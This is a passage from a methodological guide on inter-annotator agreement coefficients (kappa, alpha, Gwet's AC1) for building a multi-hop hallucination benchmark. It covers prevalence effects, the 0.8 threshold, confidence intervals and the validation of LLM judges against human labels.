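Alpha is slightly higher than pi here (0.446 against 0.444) because of the term $n-1$. Krippendorff's model of chance draws two labels from the pool without putting the first one back, which makes a mismatch a little more likely. This correction has little effect with 400 labels, but it can double the result in a tiny sample. In Krippendorff's example, where two observers judge ten items and agree on six, alpha is 0.095 and pi would be 0.048. For two annotators, alpha is equivalent to Scott's pi apart from this small-sample correction, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa.

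Alpha is practical because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Suppose three annotators label "Jon Pell founded Halden Works", two as hallucinated and one as sound. Their labels form six ordered pairs, two of which match. Krippendorff divides each pair's count by the number of labels minus one, here two, so the step contributes three values in total, one for each label. A step with only one label forms no pairs and is excluded. In one of his worked examples, four observers leave 7 of 48 cells empty and one unit has a single label. Alpha for the remaining 40 values is 0.743.

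Alpha can also give some disagreements less weight than others. Under the labelling guide, a dispute between "hallucinated" and "inherited" seems less serious than one between "hallucinated" and "supported", so developers could give it half the weight. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted coefficients for many language tasks but concede that they make the value even harder to interpret. For this benchmark, it is simpler to calculate unweighted alpha twice, once on hallucinated against everything else, the distinction that determines the model scores, and once on all six labels, to help revise the guide.

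| Coefficient | Labels it can handle | Shares used for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two annotators on every step | Each annotator's own |
| Scott's pi | Two per step | Pooled |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number per step, from any annotators | Pooled |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number per step, with gaps | Pooled, with a small-sample correction |

Alpha is the safest default of the four, since it still works when an annotator skips a response or leaves halfway through.

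### The dispute over rare labels

None of these coefficients avoids the drop from 0.80 to 0.44. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it in 1990 as a paradox, because annotators can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* traces the literature on this paradox to their work. They also identified the second oddity, that kappa can rise when annotators' label shares diverge.

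Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 models on one attribute and agreed on 13, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same score, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. If every score was the same, kappa is undefined, not zero, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, reports that a handful of rare labels on different items can make alpha negative despite high raw agreement.

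Kilem Gwet proposed a different chance term. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presents the resulting coefficient, AC1, as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa. It keeps the formula $(A_o-A_e)/(1-A_e)$. For $k$ labels, with $p_j$ the pooled share of label $j$, its expected agreement is

$$A_e=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j(1-p_j)$$

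With two labels, AC1's chance term becomes $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.5 and equals 1 minus the chance term in Scott's pi. For the skewed set, expected agreement is 0.82 under pi and 0.18 under AC1, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

AC1 often matches people's impression of the data better than kappa does. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases when diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which the paper describes as a change from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this interpretation because those labels come from kappa and don't apply to AC1.

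A more serious objection is that AC1 can be positive when annotators label independently of each other, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. The last column of the next table shows this for two annotators who each independently flag a random 10% of 200 steps. On average, both flag 2 steps, neither flags 162, and each flags 18 alone.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set | Random flagging |
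|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Agreement on "hallucinated" | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Agreement on "sound" | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

An AC1 of 0.78 for annotators who did not read the passages is hard to accept in a hallucination benchmark, because the task is to find the rare label.

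Gwet's supporters fairly object that kappa can fall when hallucinations are rarer, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose two annotators each catch 95% of hallucinated steps and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, with independent errors. Their raw agreement is 90.5% however common hallucinations are, but kappa is 0.81 when half the steps are hallucinated and 0.61 when a tenth are. A project that tests a better model, and so finds fewer hallucinations, can expect a lower kappa from the same annotators using the same guide.

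AC1 doesn't solve this, because it rises from 0.81 to 0.87 over the same change. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) also found the two coefficients moving in opposite directions in real data. Four language-model systems labelled company filings, and a change in the rule about which documents counted raised the share of positive labels from about 22% to 25%, by one estimate. In all six pairs of systems, kappa rose by 0.008 to 0.016 and AC1 fell by 0.004 to 0.009. The changes are small, but they show that both coefficients depend on prevalence.

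Krippendorff responds to the paradox by arguing that labels with little variation carry little information about reliability. Annotators who rarely use a label have had little chance to show that they can recognise it. On this view, the kappa of zero for 13 matching scores out of 14 is reasonable, because a rater who gives every model the same score has provided no evidence of being able to tell them apart. The sample needs more cases of the rare label, and a new formula can't substitute for them.

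The two sides also mean different things by reliability. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff from his critics, accuses him of redefining the term and maintains that these coefficients indicate agreement between coders, whereas Krippendorff is concerned with whether the resulting data can be trusted. When one of the equally careful annotators flags a step, the other has only a 66% chance of flagging it too if a tenth of the steps are hallucinated, compared with 90.5% if half are. Their "hallucinated" labels are less trustworthy when hallucinations are rarer because more of those labels are false alarms. A benchmark's users rely on the labels, so a lower coefficient is more accurate in that case.

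Researchers still disagree about which agreement coefficient to use. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes a growing number of complaints about kappa and alpha since 2013, and cites a comparison in which 20 agreement indices gave significantly different results on the same datasets. According to Menzner and Leidner, simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues support using AC1 when samples are small and labels are skewed, because it varies less from sample to sample. They also cite Vach and Gerke (2023) for the opposing view that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured.

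### What to report beside the coefficient

The most useful addition is the four counts, which fit on one line. Readers can use them to calculate every coefficient above and don't have to accept the developers' choice of coefficient.

Next come the two figures for agreement on each label, which Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed as a supplement to kappa. If both annotators flag $a$ steps, and one of them alone flags $b$ and the other alone flags $c$, agreement on "hallucinated" is

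$$\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

For the skewed set this is 20/40, or 50%, so when one annotator flags a step, there is an even chance that the other did too. The same formula gives 94% for "sound". Di Eugenio and Glass thought that such figures would be too many to take in for a scheme with several categories, and recommended reporting kappa, pi and $2A_o-1$ instead. The last of these assumes that both labels are equally likely by chance. It is 0.80 for both the balanced and skewed sets, which hides the weak agreement on flagged steps that developers need to see. Because this benchmark has only one label of interest, reporting both percentages adds just two figures, which readers can easily take in.

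Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and reporting raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. A report on the skewed set could read:

Two annotators separately labelled 200 steps and agreed on 180 (90%). Both marked 10 steps as hallucinated and 170 as sound, and each marked another 10 as hallucinated that the other marked as sound. Agreement was 50% on the "hallucinated" label and 94% on "sound". Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure chosen in advance, was 0.45, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.88.

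A real report would add a confidence interval and the number of responses from which the steps came.

Reporting several coefficients is useful only if researchers take the low ones seriously. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media comments, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each stage. Kappa was as low as 0.000 where one annotator used only the dominant label. The paper attributes this to the prevalence paradox and concludes from raw agreement and AC1 that reliability was consistently strong. For the stages with a kappa near zero, it is safer to conclude that the sample provides almost no information about the rarer label.

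Developers can improve the agreement sample by adding steps that are more likely to be hallucinated, for example from weaker models or from items with a missing passage. This gives annotators more of the difficult cases. It will also raise kappa simply because hallucinated steps are more common in the sample, so developers should publish their share in both the agreement sample and the full benchmark.

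The same problem returns when alpha is calculated separately for each type of step. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text, calculated alpha separately for material that annotators almost always redacted and material that they almost never did. Both values were low despite high raw agreement, because the annotators' decisions hardly varied within each type. Alpha might also be low for the first hop of a chain if nearly every model correctly identifies Halden Works as the builder. For subsets like this, the counts are more informative than a coefficient.

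### Agreement figures from two multi-hop studies

*KG-o1* doesn't print the full table behind its kappa of 0.795, but its other numbers are enough to rebuild it. Of the 387 questions, one student kept 303 and the other kept 311, and they disagreed on 26. The second student kept eight more than the first, so the 26 must divide into 9 that only the first kept and 17 that only the second kept:

| | Second student keeps | Second student rejects | Total |
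|---|---|---|---|
| First student keeps | 294 | 9 | 303 |
| First student rejects | 17 | 67 | 84 |
| Total | 311 | 76 | 387 |

Raw agreement is 361/387, or 93.3%, and expected agreement is (303 × 311 + 84 × 76) / 387², or 67.2%, which gives the reported kappa of 0.795. Agreement was 96% on "keep" and 84% on "reject", which is good for both labels. However, the questions both annotators kept, plus the nine disputed ones that the students later approved, should give a test set of 303 questions, but it has 307.

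The agreement figure of 0.795 concerns which questions to keep. The students judged whether each question and answer was correct and coherent, but did not label any model's reasoning. Anyone building a hallucination benchmark from these questions could cite the figure as evidence that the items are sound, but would have to measure agreement on hallucinated hops separately.

*StepGap* is closer to the task because its two annotators labelled 181 model-written steps. About 59% of the steps had a gap in their evidence, so the classes are balanced enough that prevalence should not distort the overall kappa of 0.704 much. If both annotators flagged roughly that share, their raw agreement was about 86%, and they disagreed on around 26 steps.

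Kappa by type of gap was 0.71 for irrelevant evidence, 0.68 for contradicted claims and 0.43 for a "missing bridge", or relevant evidence that falls short of the claim. Only nine steps had a missing bridge. The paper attributes the 0.43 to this low number and rules out systematic disagreement. With so few steps, the estimate is certainly very rough. If each annotator had applied the label to nine steps, with four in common, kappa would be 0.42 and raw agreement 94%. One more shared step would raise kappa to 0.53, and one fewer would lower it to 0.30.

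But nine cases are too few to tell whether the annotators understood the label differently or disagreed by chance. The overall score of 0.704 doesn't show that they applied this label consistently. Many multi-hop hallucinations will resemble this type, since a passage about Halden Works that doesn't name its founder leaves the same kind of gap. If a label like this matters to a project, more examples are needed before measuring agreement on it.

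### Agreement on hops and on chains

A response counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated hop, so a single mistaken label can change the verdict on the whole chain. If an annotator wrongly flags 2% of sound hops, and the errors are independent, the probability of labeling a sound four-hop chain correctly is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%. The annotator therefore wrongly flags about 8% of sound four-hop chains, compared with about 4% of sound two-hop chains. With two such annotators, raw agreement is 96% on sound hops and 86% on sound four-hop chains.

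Kappa behaves differently, because hallucinated chains are more common than hallucinated hops. The next table assumes that 10% of hops are hallucinated, that each annotator catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, and that all errors are independent.

| | Single hops | Four-hop chains |
|---|---|---|
| Share that each annotator flags | 9.8% | 33.8% |
| Raw agreement | 93.3% | 81.3% |
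| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Raw agreement is 12 points lower for chains than for hops, but kappa barely changes because the agreement expected by chance is also lower for chains. With other error rates, kappa could fall further or even rise, so a coefficient calculated for hops can't replace one calculated for chains.

Real errors are not independent, and two annotators who disagree about one hop can still agree that the chain is hallucinated because of another. If disagreements about steps had been independent in Chu and colleagues' data, a little under 80% of responses would have had no disputed step, but the annotators gave the same overall verdict on 89.9%.

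Human annotators who flag steps indiscriminately could look good if the developers compared only their verdicts on whole chains. This problem appeared when *StepGap* tested several automatic checkers. Two of them flagged about 95% of all steps and had the highest F1 score of any checker, 91.4%, for finding a gap somewhere in a wrong answer, because most of the answers were wrong and nearly every one got a flag. On individual steps, they did no better than chance at separating those with a gap from those without.

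Developers should calculate agreement on hops to find faults in the guide, and on chains to support the published hallucination rate. They should break down both chain-level agreement and the hallucination rate by number of hops.

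## Where the 0.8 threshold comes from and what it shows

Most projects judge their agreement coefficient by whether it reaches 0.8. That threshold comes from a comment on practice in another field, and a benchmark that meets it can still contain many wrong labels.

### Two sets of conventions

Computational linguists usually trace 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, in which people label material such as newspaper articles by hand and researchers draw conclusions from the labels. Content analysts generally considered values above 0.8 good and drew only tentative conclusions when values were between 0.67 and 0.8. The two thresholds may come from a 1969 television study by Brouwer, Clark, Gerbner and Krippendorff, but this is unconfirmed.

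Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) brought both levels into computational linguistics. Dialogue researchers were measuring agreement in several incompatible ways, and Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure. She repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level "depends entirely on what one intends to do with the coding", and added that dialogue may be inherently harder to label than the subject of a newspaper article. Researchers adopted the levels more readily than the caveats. By 2008, Reidsma and Carletta complained in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that the field often regarded 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off".

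Krippendorff's original remark was about researchers who correlate two hand-coded variables. If the codes are too unreliable, the correlations tend to be insignificant. Carletta puts the threshold for this at 0.7 in the 1996 paper and 0.8 in the 2008 one. A hallucination rate is a count, not a correlation, so there is no particular reason the same threshold should suit it.

Krippendorff later became stricter, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", as Artstein and Poesio report. They also cite a 2002 textbook by Neuendorf, which concludes that everyone would accept 0.9, that 0.8 is acceptable in most situations, and that researchers disagree about anything lower. According to ATLAS.ti's summary, Krippendorff's 2019 advice was to reject data below 0.667, usually accept it from 0.8, and use a stricter cut-off if the results could put someone's life at risk.

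Medical researchers often use a different convention, a set of verbal bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977.

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Reject |
| 0 to 0.2 | Slight | Reject |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | Reject |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Substantial | Reject below 0.667, tentative conclusions above it |
| 0.8 to 1 | Almost perfect | Usually accept |

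A project can pass under one convention and fail under another. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026) had three experts label hallucinations and reasoning failures in answers to questions, some of them multi-hop. Kappa for the three pairs of experts was 0.753, 0.784 and 0.807. The paper compares these values with a "conventional 0.60 threshold" from Landis and Koch and concludes that the labels are consistent enough to support its analysis, but only one pair reached the 0.8 threshold in Krippendorff's convention.

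*Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a hallucination benchmark in four languages, reports kappa values both above and below 0.8. Two native speakers per language checked whether an edited text contained a clear hallucination, and kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. The paper describes all four as substantial to near-perfect agreement. Under a strict 0.8 threshold, the English labels would pass and the Arabic ones would fail, although the difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

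Artstein and Poesio reviewed a decade of agreement studies in computational linguistics and found that researchers had not settled on an adequate level of agreement. They call choosing one "little more than a black art". In their own projects, only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, so they think 0.8 is a good threshold if the field needs one. But they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, because researchers have built useful collections of labelled discourse at about 0.7. They also oppose requiring a threshold for publication, and ask researchers to publish the full table of labels and explain how the annotators worked.

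### Turning 0.8 into wrong labels

Developers can choose a threshold more sensibly if they know how many wrong labels it allows. Suppose that a share $p$ of steps is truly hallucinated, and that each annotator mislabels a share $e$ of the hallucinated steps and the same share of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share $2e(1-e)$ of steps. Each annotator flags a share

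$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

of all steps, so by chance they would disagree on a share $2q(1-q)$. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{e(1-e)}{q(1-q)}$$

When half the steps are hallucinated, $q$ is 0.5 whatever the error rate $e$, and the formula simplifies to $\kappa=(1-2e)^2$. A kappa of 0.8 then gives $e=(1-\sqrt{0.8})/2$, or 5.3%.

When a tenth of the steps are hallucinated, the same kappa gives a lower error rate of 2.1%, but most of the errors are sound steps labeled "hallucinated". Out of 1,000 steps, 100 are hallucinated, and an annotator catches 98 of them. The annotator also wrongly flags 19 of the 900 sound steps, so 19 of the 117 flags, or 16%, are wrong.

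| Kappa | Error rate, 50% hallucinated | Error rate, 10% hallucinated | Wrong share of "hallucinated" labels, 10% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.3% | 5.1% | 33% |
| 0.667 | 9.2% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 6.7% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 8% |

These figures depend heavily on the two assumptions. Annotators may make errors at different rates on sound and hallucinated steps. For example, if a tenth of steps are hallucinated, two annotators will also have a kappa of 0.8 if they never flag a sound step but each miss 18% of the hallucinated ones. Every step they flag is hallucinated, but the benchmark undercounts hallucinations by almost a fifth.

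Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because some steps are hard for everyone. ATLAS.ti says an alpha of 0.8 means that 80% of the data is coded better than chance. This would be accurate if two annotators knew the right label for the same 80% of steps and guessed on the rest. If half the steps are hallucinated and the guesses are coin tosses, each annotator mislabels 10% of all steps, nearly twice the 5.3% in the table. Real annotators probably fall between the two models, so the table likely understates their error rate.

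The table also describes only one annotator's labels. If two people label every step, a step they both flag is much more likely to be hallucinated. With a kappa of 0.8 and a tenth of steps hallucinated, only about 0.4% of the steps that both flag would be sound. This is a good argument for labelling everything twice if the budget allows, though it relies even more on the annotators making their errors independently.

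The tolerable amount of error depends on how the labels are used. Random errors at this level would not reverse a comparison between hallucination rates of 60% and 30%, like those for Claude Opus 4.5 without and with web search in HalluHard. They matter more when developers use the labels to test a judge model. If 16% of the "hallucinated" labels are wrong, a judge that made no mistakes would appear to miss 16% of the hallucinated steps, and the developers might replace it with a worse judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

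### Confidence intervals and acceptance rules

A coefficient also depends on which steps were sampled. Bootstrapping is a common way to estimate how much it could vary from sample to sample. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

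*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five observers read newspaper articles about a political race and rated the challenger's chances on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Not every observer rated all 40 articles, so there were 159 ratings in total. Alpha was 0.760, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.808. The chance that the true alpha is below 0.8 is about 95%, but the chance that it is below 0.7 is only about 1%. Whether the ratings are reliable enough therefore depends on the minimum alpha, which the researchers have to choose themselves.

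In their example, alpha is 0.760 when disagreements between neighbouring points on the scale count as minor, but only 0.477 for the same ratings when every mismatch counts equally. A project that reports alpha or compares it with a threshold should therefore specify which version it used.

Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, describes a program that resamples pairs of labels, holds the disagreement expected by chance fixed, and counts how often alpha falls below a required minimum. He suggests a minimum of 0.8 and 20,000 repetitions. For a multi-hop benchmark, drawing pairs one at a time would probably make the confidence interval too narrow, so resampling whole questions, as Valjakka and colleagues did, is safer.

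Their two annotators disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.808. This is above 0.8, but two more disagreements would have lowered it to about 0.795. The 95% interval runs from 0.729 to 0.879. The next table compares three possible acceptance rules, using this study and the newspaper example.

| Data | Coefficient | 95% interval | Estimate at least 0.8 | Lower bound at least 0.8 | Lower bound at least 0.667 |
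|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 0.760 | 0.708 to 0.808 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Valjakka and colleagues, all answers | 0.808 | 0.729 to 0.879 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| HotpotQA answers only | 0.832 | 0.642 to 0.968 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| TruthfulQA answers only | 0.690 | 0.544 to 0.816 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The multi-hop answers, which come from HotpotQA, have the highest coefficient in the table, 0.832, but also the widest interval. There are only 102 of them, and annotators disagreed on six, so the coefficient is weak evidence that annotators agree better on multi-hop answers than on others.

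A rule based on the estimated kappa is easy to pass by luck. If half the steps are hallucinated and the true kappa is 0.75, a sample of 100 independent steps will give an estimate above 0.8 about 22% of the time. With 300 steps, this falls to about 10%. Developers who test several versions of a guide on small samples and stop at the first value above 0.8 will pass even more often.

Requiring the lower bound to reach 0.8 prevents most of this but takes a lot of labelling. Even with a true kappa of 0.85, a project would need about 430 balanced steps to have a 50% chance of passing, and more if hallucinations are rare. A reasonable compromise is to require an estimate of at least 0.8 and a lower bound of at least 0.667. Valjakka and colleagues' full sample meets both conditions, but the HotpotQA part alone does not. The developers should choose the rule before they see any labels.

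Some papers instead test whether kappa is significantly greater than zero. This adds very little. Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa, pointed out in 1960 that researchers usually expect much more from their labels than agreement beyond chance.

### Disagreement with a pattern

Two datasets with the same kappa can cause different amounts of trouble, depending on whether their errors are random. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation. They generated 3,000 cases, each with one feature and one of five labels, so they knew every true label. They then made 200 versions of the data, with kappas from 0 to 1, by corrupting the labels to imitate human mistakes. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted cases. They tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, which are all that researchers normally have, and once against the true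 ones.

When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the network mostly did not reproduce them, and some of its correct predictions counted as wrong because the label was wrong. Even labels with a very low kappa could be used to train a useful classifier.

But when the simulated annotators overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. It then looked more accurate than it was because the test labels had the same fault.

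How low kappa had to fall before scores were inflated depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. When the relationship was very strong, inflation occurred only below about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, inflation began between 0.67 and 0.8, a range researchers commonly tolerate. When it was weak, inflation could begin above 0.8, so a dataset could pass the usual threshold and still give misleading scores.

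The simulation has one feature, five labels of similar frequency and a single kind of bias, so its turning points will not carry over to other data. Reidsma and Carletta report that the general pattern was the same with alpha in place of kappa and with larger or smaller datasets. Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement is a poor guide to how well a program can learn from labels. They argue that agreement studies are meant to test whether the labels capture something real, which a program's success cannot establish because it can also learn a meaningless pattern well.

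A benchmark for hallucination detectors can have the same problem. If annotators tend to flag any step that contains a year, a detector that does the same will score well. Patterned errors can also distort the rankings in a benchmark for models, even though nothing is trained on the labels. If 2.1% of the labels were wrong at random, true hallucination rates of 10% and 20% would be measured as 11.7% and 21.3%, leaving the gap almost unchanged. But if annotators wrongly flag 4% of the sound steps from a model that writes long, detailed sentences, and none from a more concise model, two models with a true rate of 10% would have measured rates of 13.6% and 10%.

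To look for patterns in disagreements, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the disputed cases and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. This test can't reveal a pattern when there are only two labels, because in every disputed step one annotator chose "hallucinated" and the other chose "sound". Developers should instead count how often each annotator labelled the disputed steps "hallucinated".

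Valjakka and colleagues' figures show why this count is worth publishing. With 29 disagreements in 300 answers, kappa could be at most 0.807 if each annotator had flagged about half of the disputed answers. The maximum rises slightly as the split becomes less even. If the published 0.808 is exact to the third decimal, one annotator must have flagged at least 25 of the 29, and so at least 21 more answers than the other. The hallucination rate on these 300 answers would then differ by at least seven percentage points depending on whose labels the researchers used, even though kappa is above 0.8.

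### Errors that both annotators make

Agreement studies cannot detect an error that both annotators make. In the second passage of the repaired Corran Bridge item, Edda Renn managed Halden Works. If a model writes that Renn founded it, and both annotators skim the passage and accept the step, they agree on a wrong label. The usual causes of shared errors are a misleading rule in the guide, similar training, or a plausible assumption that most people would make. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice. They recommend using more than two annotators, but this won't help if the guide is wrong.

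Krippendorff considers accuracy, meaning agreement with a trusted standard, stronger evidence than agreement between annotators. Such standards are rare in content analysis because researchers who already had the right codes would not need annotators. Benchmark developers can create a standard because they control the passages. They can write about 50 steps whose labels are beyond dispute, such as "Edda Renn founded Halden Works", and mix them with real model outputs.

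The annotators' mistakes on these steps give a direct estimate of their error rate without assuming independence. The estimate is rough, since an annotator who makes no mistakes on 50 steps could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%. It is also probably too low, because steps written by hand are often easier to judge than the errors models make naturally.

### When annotators disagree for good reason

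Suppose the second passage stated only that Mira Oste set up the workshop that later became Halden Works, and a model wrote that she founded Halden Works. One careful annotator might accept this and another might object that the workshop is not the company, without either being mistaken. Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge that annotators sometimes disagree so much that one may question whether a single correct answer exists.

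Some researchers would therefore keep both labels. If five of ten annotators flag a step, the split is information about the step that a majority vote or an adjudicator would erase. It may also be unfair to penalise a model for a reading that half of careful readers share. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a study of invented figures in financial text, found that kappa was 0.883 for amounts of money, 0.657 for a less obvious kind of invented figure, and 0.451 for implicit claims. The paper attributes the lowest value to the inherent subjectivity of detecting implicit claims. If so, further training would not remove the disagreement and might only teach annotators to hide it.

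But a pass-or-fail benchmark needs a settled label for every hop. If a response's only suspect hop is labelled half-hallucinated, the benchmark can't pass or fail the response. Developers could average the annotators' verdicts instead, but users would find a rate harder to interpret.

Developers can also rewrite an ambiguous passage, which someone who studies newspaper articles cannot do. Ambiguity may also be less common than it seems, since fewer than 1% of sentences were ambiguous under Ding and colleagues' strict rules for labelling summaries. Low agreement on a subtle category can come just as easily from a vague definition as from an ambiguous passage.

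The case for settled labels is stronger when a benchmark's developers write the passages themselves. But seeking settled labels carries a risk, because the quickest way to raise agreement is to delete every disputed item, which may remove the subtle hallucinations most worth measuring. Artstein and Poesio make a similar point about labelling schemes, which must be sophisticated enough to be useful and simple enough for others to reproduce. Rewriting a disputed item is better than deleting it. If the wording cannot be fixed, the developers can leave the step out of the main rate, publish the annotators' separate labels, and report how much the rate would change under each reading.

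### What to do at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85

Before acting on any of these values, developers should check that the sample contains enough hallucinated steps. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where nearly every label was "correct", experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but kappa was only 0.067.

At 0.6, with a reasonable number of hallucinated steps, the labels are not good enough for scoring models. Up to a third of the "hallucinated" labels could be wrong under the simple model above, and more if the annotators find the same steps difficult. The developers should use the disputed steps to find the faulty rule, rewrite it and test the new guide on fresh outputs. If the disputes are scattered across the labels, careless annotators or unclear passages are more likely causes than a faulty rule.

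Sometimes a single category causes the low agreement, as with the implicit claims in financial text. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* recommends that people verify those labels before anyone uses them. A multi-hop benchmark could do the same for a category with low agreement, and leave it out of the main hallucination rate until agreement improves.

A coefficient of 0.75 is good enough for provisional results. Revising the guide once more would be worthwhile, but the developers can also compensate by having two people label every response and an adjudicator settle disagreements, as long as they still report the original coefficient. They should then calculate each model's hallucination rate separately from each annotator's labels. If the two annotators' labels put a pair of models in opposite orders, the benchmark can't rank those models.

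At a kappa of 0.85, the developers can normally freeze the guide and start scoring if the lower bound is acceptable and the disagreements don't all run in one direction. This level is realistic for labels on parts of a reasoning process. In *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical benchmark, two evaluators with medical backgrounds separately labelled hallucinations at three stages of reasoning, with kappas of 0.861, 0.822 and 0.820.

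A medical benchmark that informs decisions about patients might need a coefficient above 0.85, because at that level around one in eight "hallucinated" labels could be wrong if hallucinations are rare. For most other projects, raising the coefficient from 0.85 to 0.9 is probably a poor use of the annotators' time. The developers would learn more if the annotators labelled more four-hop responses, which are usually the scarcest in the sample, or checked steps whose correct labels the developers already know.

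## Automatic judges and scoring

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, annotators needed about four minutes to label each MuSiQue response. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 hours to label the 15,000 responses from a benchmark with 1,000 items and 15 models, and each new model would add about 67 hours. Developers therefore usually use a judge model, which takes the labelling guide, the passages and the response as input and returns the labels. People still have to label a sample to check the judge, because a judge that misapplies the guide will repeat the mistake across thousands of responses.

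### Seven judges and two criteria

Valjakka and colleagues tested what happens when a judge applies a different criterion from the people it replaces. They drew 100 questions from TriviaQA, 101 from the multi-hop HotpotQA, and 99 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered all 300 questions. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven judge models then labelled the same answers with three different prompts.

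Under the faithfulness prompt, the judge had to flag any claim that the short reference answer did not support. Under the correctness prompt, a detail missing from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false, and the judge had to answer a series of yes-or-no questions. A longer version of the correctness prompt added rules for unusual cases.

GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 answers from Llama-3-8B under two prompts, and the results show how much the prompt matters. The annotator flagged 134 of the answers (44.7%). Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 243 (81%). It caught all but one of the annotator's 134, but it also flagged 110 answers that the annotator had accepted. Under the correctness prompt, it flagged 141 (47%), with 20 false alarms and 13 misses, and its kappa with the annotator rose from 0.306 to 0.779.

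The next table covers all seven judges. Kappa is averaged over the three answering models, and the counts are for all 900 answers, of which the annotator flagged 401.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms / misses, faithfulness prompt | False alarms / misses, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
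| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 / 50 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 / 61 | 51 / 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 / 48 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two strongest judges, but their results under the faithfulness prompt were at opposite ends of the table. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed the prompt literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted many true details that the reference lacked. Choosing a more capable judge therefore doesn't determine which criterion it will apply.

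A few simple test cases are not enough to validate a judge. Llama-3-8B passed all six that the researchers wrote for the correctness prompt, but it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers under that same prompt.

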